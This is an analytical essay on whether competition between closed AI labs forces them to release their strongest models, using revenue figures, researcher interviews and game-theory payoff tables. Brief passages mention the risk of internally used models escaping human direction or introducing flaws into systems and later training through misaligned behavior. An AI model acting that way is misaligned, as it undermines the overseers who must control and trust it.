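# Release competition among closed AI labs as a check on withholding frontier models

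## Withholding a model, and the argument that rivals make it impossible

A closed AI lab trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and sells access to them without publishing the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell their strongest public models this way. Such a lab can train a model stronger than anything on the market and keep it for its own staff. The common objection is that it could not do this for long, because rival labs would release models about as good and take its business. This pressure is release competition, and it is an open question whether it is strong enough to stop any single lab from withholding its best model.

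Whether rivals can stop a lab from withholding its best model matters because that model is also a research tool. Models now write much of the code at the labs that build them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that a lab with sole use of the strongest model may therefore build the next one faster than anyone else, and has little reason to share it with competitors. Outsiders also cannot see what a withheld model can do. When a released product goes wrong, the public notices and companies often respond. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use removes this check entirely, even though a lab's internal decisions determine which products exist later. Anthropic and OpenAI staff are debating whether future frontier models should stay internal, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models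 are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

### From training to release

A lab first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant. It saves copies along the way and tests them. Its own staff eventually start using an early version while the company and outside evaluators continue testing. The lab decides who else gets the model only after these steps.

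Anthropic trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. According to its system card (the report a lab publishes on a model's abilities and risks), early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on February 24. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then decided against general sale and gave access to a small number of organizations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only.

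Labs use models internally before releasing them, often for months, and not just as a fallback when a model fails to reach the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public did.

### What counts as withholding

Public release means making a model available to any paying customer, through an app or a programming interface. Restricted release means giving it only to chosen outsiders, such as security firms or government agencies. Internal use means a lab using a model for its own work, including AI research, whether or not the lab also releases it.

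That last clause departs from some of the literature. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that a lab may also be using a publicly sold model for its most sensitive work, and they prefer "unreleased" for models that only the developer can use. The wider sense is more useful here too, because a lab can still use a model it sells, so any gain from withholding the model has to come from something other than the lab's own use of it.

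A lab withholds a model when it has finished the model but chooses not to release it publicly, either temporarily or permanently. A lab that is still training or testing a model is not withholding it, though the distinction can be unclear because a lab can always find a reason to keep testing.

A lab's withheld gap is easy to confuse with its lead over a rival. If lab A's best internal model has capability $I_A$ and its best publicly released model has capability $P_A$, on some common scale, then its withheld gap is $I_A - P_A$. Its lead over lab B is the time B needs to reach today's $I_A$. A lab can have a large withheld gap and no lead if its rivals are withholding equally strong models. Customers can compare only the public models, so they cannot tell whether this is the case.

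Outsiders sometimes learn about withheld models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that an unreleased model more powerful than its Astra model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This showed a gap between OpenAI's internal and public models, but publishing a proof does not close that gap, because the model itself remains unreleased. Access to the models themselves provides better evidence. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an independent evaluator, examine their most capable internal models for a report on the risks of internal use.

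### Degrees and motives

Labs can withhold a model to different degrees, and the argument from competition applies much more strongly to some than to others. The mildest form is a delay, after which everyone can buy the model. A restricted release, as with Mythos Preview, gives access to some outsiders but not to the general public.

A lab can also release a weaker version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same underlying weights. Fable 5 went on general sale in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that detect requests on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 comes with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The gap between the two products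 is close to zero for most work, but on security tasks Fable 5 performs only about as well as the older model, so a single number for the gap can hide how much it varies by subject.

The most extreme form of withholding is permanent internal use. Stix and colleagues give the startup Safe Superintelligence as a likely example. Its stated plan is to build one product, a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep every earlier model internal. But it is a weak test of the argument that rivals make withholding impossible, because it sells nothing and so has no customers to lose to a rival.

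Labs have three main motives for withholding a model. The first is safety, the reason Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview. The second is research advantage. Whitfill argues in a forum post that if OpenAI used each model to train the next and then sold GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier generations. The third is scarce computing power, since a chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time.

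A rival's release affects these motives differently. Once a comparable model is on sale elsewhere, withholding one's own prevents less harm, because a determined attacker can use the other one. Withholding also no longer denies competitors a research tool. But the rival's release does not ease a shortage of chips, so competition should have the least influence on a lab that withholds to save computing power, at least until it needs the revenue to buy more chips.

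A lab can also pursue the research motive without withholding a model from everyone. In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the GPT-5 launch. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* treats the episode as evidence of how much labs want each other's tools. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect attempts to use it for frontier AI development. Anthropic says they are there for safety, because it does not want to speed up developers who may lack adequate safeguards. The effect on competitors is the same whatever the reason, so outsiders will often struggle to infer a lab's motive from its conduct.

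### The argument from competition

The case that withholding cannot last has four premises:

1. A rival has, or soon will have, a comparable model.
2. The rival will release it.
3. That release takes customers, capital or staff from the lab that withholds.
4. The loss outweighs what the lab gains by withholding.

Therefore the lab releases.

A version of this appears in Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a set of interviews with 25 researchers. One of them, a startup founder, said that labs want to win against each other, that they must raise vast sums every year by showing investors growing revenue, and that "holding a model back is expensive". (More of the interviewees expected labs to keep research-capable models inside than to sell them.)

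The industry's recent behavior supports the first two premises. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and buys from these labs, described a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The support for the other two is financial. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, argued that a lab recoups a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after broad release. After that, he argued, competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was discussing government limits on release, but a week of delay costs a lab the same amount when the lab chooses it.

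For the argument to work, "comparable" in premise 1 has to mean close enough that customers would switch, and "soon" has to mean within the time the lab hoped to withhold its model. Premise 2 also needs its own support. If every lab releases only because the others do, no lab has a reason to go first, and all of them withholding would be just as stable as all of them releasing. At least one rival has to want the revenue or the attention regardless of what the others do.

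Even with all four premises granted, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Customers leave when a rival's public model is better than the lab's public model. To keep them, lab A has to match what lab B sells, so that $P_A \geq P_B$. It does not have to sell its best. The largest gap that competition leaves open to A is then

$$I_A - P_B = (I_A - I_B) + (I_B - P_B).$$

The first term on the right is how far A is ahead of B, and the second is B's own withheld gap. If B releases everything it has, the second term is zero and A can hold back only its lead over B. A lab with a three-month lead could then keep its public model about three months behind its internal one for as long as the lead lasted. If B also holds something back, A can hold back that much more. On this reading, release competition sets a minimum level for public models, which depends on what rivals choose to sell.

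The argument can fail in three main ways. A long enough lead makes premise 1 false. A two-month delay requires a two-month lead, and permanent internal use requires one that never closes. An agreement between labs, or a law, makes premise 2 false, because rivals have the model but do not sell it. This binds only the companies that sign or that the law covers, so others, including makers of open-weight models that anyone can download, can still release. If internal use is valuable enough, premise 4 is false, because the lab accepts the loss of customers. Stix and colleagues thought this plausible for very advanced systems, whose use inside the company might become worth far more than the revenue from selling access.

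### Two hard cases

None of those routes touches premise 3. Two ways of doing business might, and both also strain the definitions.

In the first, a lab sells a distilled version of its best model. To distill a model, a developer collects its answers to many prompts and trains a second model, usually smaller and cheaper to run, to produce similar ones. A rival can do this to a released model and copy part of its ability, which is one reason to keep a model off the market (Fable 5 has classifiers against distillation attempts). A lab can also distill its own model. One academic whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to keep the large model internal, because selling it is uneconomical and invites copying, and to sell cheaper models distilled from it.

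Selling a distilled model while keeping the original back is withholding by the definition, since a finished model stays off the market by choice. But if the distilled model does nearly everything the original does, the lab withholds very little and has only cut its running costs. If the original is much stronger, selling the distilled model is like releasing any other weaker version, and the lab loses few customers as long as that version keeps up with the best that rivals sell. So distillation can defeat premise 3 for a lab with some lead over its rivals, but it does little to protect a lab without one from losing customers.

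In the second case, nobody outside the lab can query the model, and the lab sells finished products it made with the model. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* explains why a lab might prefer this. If one or two labs are far ahead, they do best to sell access at a high markup. If five or more are roughly level, the price of access falls and the profit moves to whoever builds the best products. A lab with a narrow lead might then reserve its best model for building software that competitors with older models cannot match.

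Such a product counts as a release if the customer's own requests reach the model. A coding assistant that passes each request to the model is a public release through an app, but an accounting program or published proof that the model wrote earlier is not. Products that run the model but accept only narrow tasks fall in between, and are best treated as releases of a weaker version because the customer can use only part of what the model can do. Mills describes a similar arrangement, in which frontier models stay inside the companies and outsiders get access through products for business, science or mathematics.

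The crowded frontier that makes premise 1 true may also weaken premise 4. If competition drives down the price of access, a lab that adopts the product strategy and stops selling access gives up less revenue. The loss would still be large today. Big Technology expects that the move would probably demolish a lab's API revenue, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed the idea. The strategy also depends on the lab having a better model than its rivals sell. If a rival sells access to a comparable model, any software company can use it to build the same products, and the lab has given up its API revenue for nothing.

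## What a lab gains and loses by keeping its best model internal

A lab that withholds its best model usually keeps selling an older or weaker one. Its losses are therefore only the extra revenue the best model would have earned and any damage from how investors and staff respond. Premise 3 of the argument from competition is that these losses are real. Premise 4 is that they outweigh the gains, which are mainly more computing power for the lab's own research, a tool that rivals lack, and less misuse.

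### Revenue

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents that automate customers' work.

Anthropic's growth slowed over the same months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, after rising about 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to its models comparing poorly with its rivals' for a time. He writes that people disliked several of its Opus models, that Fable 5 had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

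This is some evidence for premise 3, but it is weaker than it looks. Growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted long with any model, and OpenAI was cutting prices as well as releasing models. Anthropic also added more revenue than OpenAI, about $5.4 billion against about $3.3 billion. These figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). In a market growing this fast, a lab whose public models fall somewhat behind seems to lose growth before it loses existing revenue.

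Suppose, pessimistically, that withholding a new model for the whole quarter had cost Anthropic the entire $5.4 billion increase in revenue. If its costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have been about $6 billion instead of $567 million. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover that loss and several more like it.

A lab that releases late may also have to sell at a lower price. Price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have caused this. It fits Dean Ball's point that margins shrink within months of a release.

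### Investors

OpenAI has much less room than Anthropic to keep its best model internal. Its adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, although the loss per dollar of revenue fell to $1.09 from about $1.50 in the second. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. A company with losses this large has to keep attracting funding, even though an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any public listing until 2027.

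Investors cannot easily test an internal model, so they rely heavily on revenue and on the models they can see. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to release good models even if no other lab does, and premise 2 needs at least one lab like that. Google DeepMind's position is different because its parent company has other income. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought such income might make it easier for labs inside large technology companies to keep models internal.

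Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which adds another kind of pressure. It now has to publish results every quarter, and shareholders who dislike them can sell at once. But shareholders cannot vote the management out. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' returns against the responsible development of AI.

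Investors can still pay less for the stock. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount its shares. A lower share price makes raising capital more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares.

Anthropic's spending commitments probably matter more than its shareholders' votes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Anthropic's cash and credit would cover about a sixth of it. Anthropic can therefore afford to withhold a model for a few months, but not to have weak sales for years.

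Investors might also approve of some withholding. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI increasingly builds better AI, and Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Shareholders who accept that plan have a reason to give up some sales now for faster research. They have less reason to expect a costly delay for safety if, as Mowshowitz also thinks, the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

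### Switching costs and user data

A lab loses fewer customers when it is harder for them to switch. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. If that ratio held for all of Anthropic's revenue, those customers supplied very roughly $12 billion of the third quarter's $17 billion.

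These customers may have stayed because Anthropic's models were good, not because they were locked in, and an average like this can hide many departures. OpenAI's price cuts suggest that switching is fairly easy, at least for businesses that use models through a programming interface, since OpenAI would gain little by cutting prices if few of Anthropic's customers could leave.

If switching costs are high, few customers will leave during a delay of a month or two, and the lab can keep them by then releasing its model. But after a long delay, the same difficulty of switching makes it hard to win back those who did leave. New customers matter too, because they have no current supplier to switch from.

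A lab also learns from its users. Their requests show where a model fails, and the lab can train on some of them. If the lab withholds its best model, it misses the requests that only this model could handle. Little public evidence shows how valuable those requests are. The lab would still collect data through a weaker public model. OpenAI, for example, has over 100 million paying users who would keep providing it.

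Use by the lab's own staff can replace some of the missing data. Delaney and Acharya describe an internal-only coding assistant at Google, trained on the company's proprietary data, that its engineers are encouraged to use. Staff are a good substitute for customers in programming and AI research, where they are expert users, but not in medicine or law. A frontier-lab researcher in Field and colleagues' study made a similar point about revenue, arguing that labs have "vast incentives" to trade because they know so little about other fields.

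### Recruitment

In one clear case, a prominent researcher left a lab because it would not release something he had built. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, built a chatbot at Google with Daniel De Freitas. According to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), Google refused to release it, and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back. Withholding can be expensive if it drives away a key researcher, but Google had refused to launch a whole product, which is a much bigger step than keeping one model internal while selling another.

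Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. In the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Neither appears to have left over an unreleased model. 钛媒体 attributes the departures to a mismatch between Google's advertising business and the aims of its AI researchers.

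Other departures don't support premise 3 either. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), discusses a *New York* magazine article about eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Jacob Coxon, one of the eight, left Anthropic after four months because he was afraid of the models it would train next. He worried that research inside the lab would escape human direction, so keeping those models internal would not have reassured him.

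There is little evidence that labs lose staff by withholding models. Withholding might even attract researchers, because only people who work at the lab can use a withheld model. Labs are more likely to lose staff indirectly. They pay partly in shares, so if withholding a model lowers a lab's value, its employees earn less. Delaney and Acharya also warn that strict security, such as networks with no outside connection, could make it harder to hire people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

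### Computing power for research

A lab could use the chips that serve its customers to run its own research instead. One former frontier-lab scientist in Field and colleagues' study suggested that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salary. If so, a lab that spends $100,000 running its model as a researcher would save $900,000 compared with hiring people for the same work.

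For withholding, though, the relevant comparison is between the value of research and what the lab could earn by selling the same computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, $100,000 of computing power corresponds to about $208,000 of revenue, and using it for research is worth almost five times as much.

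That ratio is probably too high. The 48 cents seems to include computing power for research, which brings in no revenue directly. If half of the spending went to research, each $100,000 spent on serving customers would bring in about $417,000, and research would be worth only 2.4 times as much. The value of extra research also falls as the lab does more of it, because AIs doing research need chips for their experiments just as human researchers do. Sales also bring in cash now, which the lab can spend on more chips, while research pays off only when a later model makes money. Still, the interviewee's guess would have to be more than double the true value before selling became the better use of the chips.

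This argument is about how to divide chips between research and customers, and a lab can favor research without withholding its best model. It could release the model at a high price, or with tight limits on use, and keep most of its chips for research. A lab that withholds its best model and sells a weaker one still needs chips to serve customers, so it saves only the extra computing power the better model would have needed. That saving is large if the better model is very large, and small otherwise.

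When chips are scarce, a lab also loses less revenue by withholding a new model, because it could not have served everyone who wanted it. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter, nearly 30% of its revenue, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a lab in this position has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing power elsewhere.

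### The fast follower

Withholding also keeps the model away from rivals. Whitfill's fast-follower argument shows how much this could matter once AI does most of the work of building AI. Suppose GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8 each cost OpenAI $10 billion to develop. OpenAI has spent $30 billion by the time it sells access to GPT-8, and a rival could then use GPT-8 to build its own GPT-9, paying only for access. Whitfill concludes that the follower could take the lead after spending far less.

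The follower would find it hard to take the lead by this route alone. OpenAI would have had GPT-8 to itself for a while, as it had GPT-4 for six months, and could have started on GPT-9 in that time. The follower also pays the retail price. By Anthropic's figures, each dollar of sales comes with 48 cents of computing costs, so a lab using its own model gets at least twice as much use out of each dollar. And the follower still needs the chips, data and staff to train a frontier model. But on Whitfill's argument, the leader has a reason to withhold its model if release lets a rival catch up sooner and more cheaply, even if the rival never gets ahead.

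The leader could sell GPT-8 but forbid rivals from using it to build AI. Such a ban works reasonably well against a large, known company, as Anthropic showed when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It works less well against a company that hides its identity, for example by buying through a reseller. OpenAI has accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought so that competitors cannot train on them. AI research is also hard to detect because much of it looks like ordinary programming and data analysis. Strict filters, like those on Fable 5, risk blocking customers who are not building frontier models.

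A lab could instead ration access. If automated research takes an enormous amount of computing power, a cap on each customer's use would leave a rival without enough. But some ordinary customers are also very large. According to Rijo, about 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, or at least $2.5 billion in total. A cap low enough to stop a well-funded rival could easily restrict some of them. Rationing is also weaker against distillation, because a rival can collect answers to train on through many small accounts.

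If terms of use and rationing worked, a lab could sell its best model to everyone except its competitors, and keeping the model internal would lose revenue without adding protection against fast followers. The fast-follower argument therefore supports withholding only to the extent that these controls fail.

Withholding can also fail because someone steals the model. Delaney and Acharya point out that a foreign government that wants to reach the frontier must either steal an internal model or wait months for a public one, so withholding makes theft more attractive. In 2025 Google said Gemini 2.5 met the second of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. The fifth level is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, and Delaney and Acharya think it would be too expensive for any single company. Three of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted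 that labs could keep an advantage secret, citing espionage, departing employees and the chance that rivals would make the same discoveries.

### Less misuse

A lab that keeps a model internal avoids the risk that customers will misuse it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and about even greater harm from misuse in biology. Anthropic also told them that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. So a lab has a financial reason to avoid misuse as well as an ethical one.

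The safety gain from withholding a model is uncertain and hard to compare with lost sales. It is largest for a model that could contribute to a disaster, and close to zero for one that is only slightly better than models already on sale. Withholding a model also does not remove the risks of the lab's own use. Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior by the models its staff use could introduce flaws into its systems or into the training of later models.

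### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked, among other things, whether an organization with an AI system that could significantly accelerate AI research would release it or keep it internal. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

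Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. Twenty took a clear position on whether labs would release research-capable models. Ten of them expected labs to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as government intervention or differences between companies. The two results probably differ because someone can expect more internal use without predicting that labs will release none of these models.

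The study also counted how many interviews contained each reason:

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Keeping a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Internal use | Limited computing power | 10 |
| Internal use | Security and preventing the spread of capabilities | 6 |
| Public release | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Public release | Government intervention | 7 |
| Public release | Business model and culture | 6 |
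| Public release | Value of specialized outside uses | 4 |
| Public release | Belief that knowledge will spread anyway | 3 |

Interviewees mentioned financial pressure as often as limited computing power, but far more of them expected internal use than release. Some evidently recognized the pressure but thought the gains from internal use would outweigh it, which amounts to rejecting premise 4.

The interviews by Field and colleagues are weak evidence of what labs will do. The researchers invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found some through searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal connections and recommendations, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already took automated AI research seriously. The first author alone developed the categories for the reasons, and an AI model sorted interviewees' overall positions.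 The researchers do not claim to have found a consensus.

Labs also have more to lose and more to gain from withholding a model than they did at the time of the interviews. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, so withholding now puts about twelve times as much revenue at risk. The possible gains have grown because models do more of the labs' research. It is unclear from the interviews whether the possible gains or the possible losses have grown faster.

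### Selling a weaker model

A lab may be able to use its best model internally for research and still earn most of the revenue by selling a weaker one. Whitfill expects labs to do something like this, selling much weaker general models, strong but narrow models, or AI-made products.

OpenAI's recent results fit this reply to premise 3. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter when it revealed its unreleased model. Nobody outside the company knows whether that model was ready for sale, or how much more OpenAI would have earned by selling it. But as far as customers knew, no rival sold a model as strong either, so they had little reason to leave.

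A lab that keeps its best model internal can still earn revenue from a weaker one, provided the weaker model keeps up with what rivals sell and does what customers need. Most customers can use Fable 5 without missing anything, but a security firm may have to get access to Mythos 5 or look elsewhere. If only a few customers need the withheld abilities, the lab can give them restricted access and keep nearly all its revenue. This does not work if the withheld model is better at something almost everyone pays for, such as programming.

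A lab that keeps its best model internal and sells one that only matches its rivals' gives up revenue, because competition pushes down the price of comparable models, while a clearly better model can command a premium. That premium is largest when the lab is far ahead, but that is also when the lab gains most from keeping the model for research. A lab with Anthropic's spending commitments might well need the money more than the research advantage.

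The lab also has to keep updating this arrangement. When a rival releases something better, the lab has to improve its public model or start losing customers, and the easiest way may be to release the model it was withholding. It can then keep a newer model internal if it has trained one by then. A lab that is ahead can keep doing this and always have a better model than the one it sells, even though it eventually releases every model. A lab with no lead has no better model to withhold, and premise 3 holds in full for it.

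## The release decision as a game between labs

Whether a lab gains by withholding its best model depends partly on what its rivals do with theirs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, helps show when competition forces a release and when it leaves a lab free to withhold. In a simple case, two closed labs of equal strength have each just finished a comparable model. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to release the model or withhold it and keep selling an older one.

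### A worked example

Suppose each lab earns 4 if both release. If only one releases, it takes many of the other's customers and earns 7, while the other earns 1 from its older model. If both withhold, they split the market for older models and earn 3 each. A lab that withholds also gains $g$, the value of keeping the model for internal use, so it gets $1+g$ if it withholds alone and $3+g$ if both withhold. These numbers are made up for illustration.

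A lab can still use a model it sells, so $g$ covers only what the lab would lose by selling, mostly computing power for research. Secrecy adds less to $g$ here because the rival already has a comparable model, though it still keeps the model from weaker competitors. If one of Field and colleagues' interviewees is right about how valuable these models are for AI research, $g$ is large.

| | $g=2$ | $g=3.5$ | $g=5$ |
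|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab's payoff if both release | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Payoff from releasing alone | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Payoff from withholding alone | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Each lab's payoff if both withhold | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Result | Both release | One releases, one withholds | Both withhold |

With $g=2$ the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival releases, a lab gets 4 by releasing and 3 by withholding. If the rival withholds, the lab gets 7 by releasing and 5 by withholding. Releasing is better either way, so both labs release and get 4 each, although each would get 5 if both withheld. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the same term to the pace of AI development. It reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no lab can slow down alone.

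With $g=3.5$ the game is chicken, in which each lab's best choice is the opposite of its rival's. A lab should withhold if its rival releases (a payoff of 4.5 against 4) and release if its rival withholds (7 against 6.5). One lab ends up releasing and the other withholding, and each would rather be the one that releases. If they cannot settle which one releases, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to release with probability $4-g$, or one half, so both withhold a quarter of the time. A lab can therefore withhold without being worse off, but its rival is usually selling a comparable model.

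With $g=5$ a lab does better by withholding whatever its rival does, and competition has no hold on either of them.

The boundaries between these games are at $g=3$ and $g=4$. If the rival releases, a lab does better by withholding when $1+g>4$, which means $g>3$. If the rival withholds, the lab does better by withholding when $3+g>7$, which means $g>4$. In this example, premise 4 of the argument from competition (that the loss from withholding outweighs the gain) means that $g$ is below 3 when the rival releases.

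If $g$ is below 1, the labs would rather both release than both withhold, so an agreement to withhold would not help them. Game theorists call this Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an AI race of this type. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. The race becomes a dilemma only because unsafe players also build up a risk of disaster for themselves. Once that risk can rise above about 13%, two safe players do better over the whole race than two unsafe ones. Similarly, labs with little to gain from internal use might still prefer joint withholding if they feared that a release that went wrong would ruin them.

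*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table for the choice between racing and restraint, and warns against relying much on anything except the order of the payoffs. It also argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is risky enough, and makes opponents likely enough to race too, that it is not in an actor's own interest. Only the order of the payoffs matters in the release example too, as long as the labs play only once.

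### When the gain depends on the rival

So far $g$ has been the same whatever the rival does, which is doubtful because part of the gain comes from getting ahead of the rival. If both labs withhold, both do faster research and neither pulls ahead, so that part cancels out.

Suppose each lab keeps only half of $g$ when both withhold. At $g=2$, joint withholding then gives each lab $3+1=4$, the same as joint release, so a pact to withhold would gain them nothing. At $g=5$, where joint withholding looked secure, each lab now gets 5.5 if both withhold, so either would do better to release alone and earn 7. The other would still withhold, since that earns it 6 and joint release would earn it 4. For both labs to withhold regardless of what the other did, $g$ would have to exceed 8.

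A safety motive has the opposite effect, because most of the safety benefit comes only when both labs withhold. If a lab values keeping all such models off the market at 5 and the research gain is zero, each lab gets 8 if both withhold, 7 if it releases alone, 4 if both release and 1 if it withholds alone. Each lab now wants to do whatever the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Two labs that trust each other can both withhold, and neither gains by releasing. But because a lab that withholds alone gets only 1, it should withhold only if it thinks the rival is at least 75% likely to do the same.

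Anthropic and OpenAI may be in a position like this. Mills reports that both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that both have struggled to make them safe enough for release. But each lab may need more time for its own safety work, and would then withhold its model regardless of what its rival did.

Distillation can also turn the game into a stag hunt, even if neither lab cares about safety. Suppose other developers quickly copy a released model and sell cheap imitations, so that releasing alone earns 4.5 instead of 7. Leave the payoff from joint release at 4, since two competing sellers have already lost most of the premium that imitators would take. With $g=2$, a lab gets 5 if both withhold and only 4.5 if it breaks ranks. It needs no threat of punishment to keep withholding, only confidence in its rival. If it thinks the rival will withhold with probability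 $p$, withholding is better when

$$5p + 3(1-p) \geq 4.5p + 4(1-p),$$

which means $p \geq 2/3$. Doubt favors release because the two possible mistakes are not equally costly. Withholding alone costs the lab 1, while releasing when the rival would have withheld costs it only 0.5. If copying also pushed the payoff from joint release below 3, withholding would be best whatever the rival did.

Restricted release is an option between the two in the example. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this option for a lab whose model can both find and exploit software flaws. Defenders need longer than attackers because they have to write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, so attackers have the advantage if everyone gets the model at once. Giving defenders access first can let them catch up, and in the paper's calculations the lab does best with such a head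 start, even after accounting for the losses from delay. The paper doesn't include a rival lab, whose own release would end the head start, so this kind of restricted release depends on the rival's restraint much as withholding for safety does.

### Repeated releases

Labs face the decision again with each new generation of models, and releasing today may hurt a lab later. Suppose two labs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with $g=2$ in every round. Both agree to withhold, and each will release every later model if the other breaks the agreement even once. Economists call this a grim-trigger strategy.

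Let $\delta$ be the weight a lab puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth $\delta$ now, a payoff two rounds away is worth $\delta^2$, and so on. A lab that keeps the agreement gets 5 in every round. One that breaks it gets 7 now and 4 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is better if

$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} \geq 7 + \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $5 \geq 7-3\delta$, so the condition is

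$$\delta \geq \frac{7-5}{7-4} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The numerator is the lab's one-time gain from breaking the agreement. The denominator is that gain plus the 1 the lab loses in each later round.

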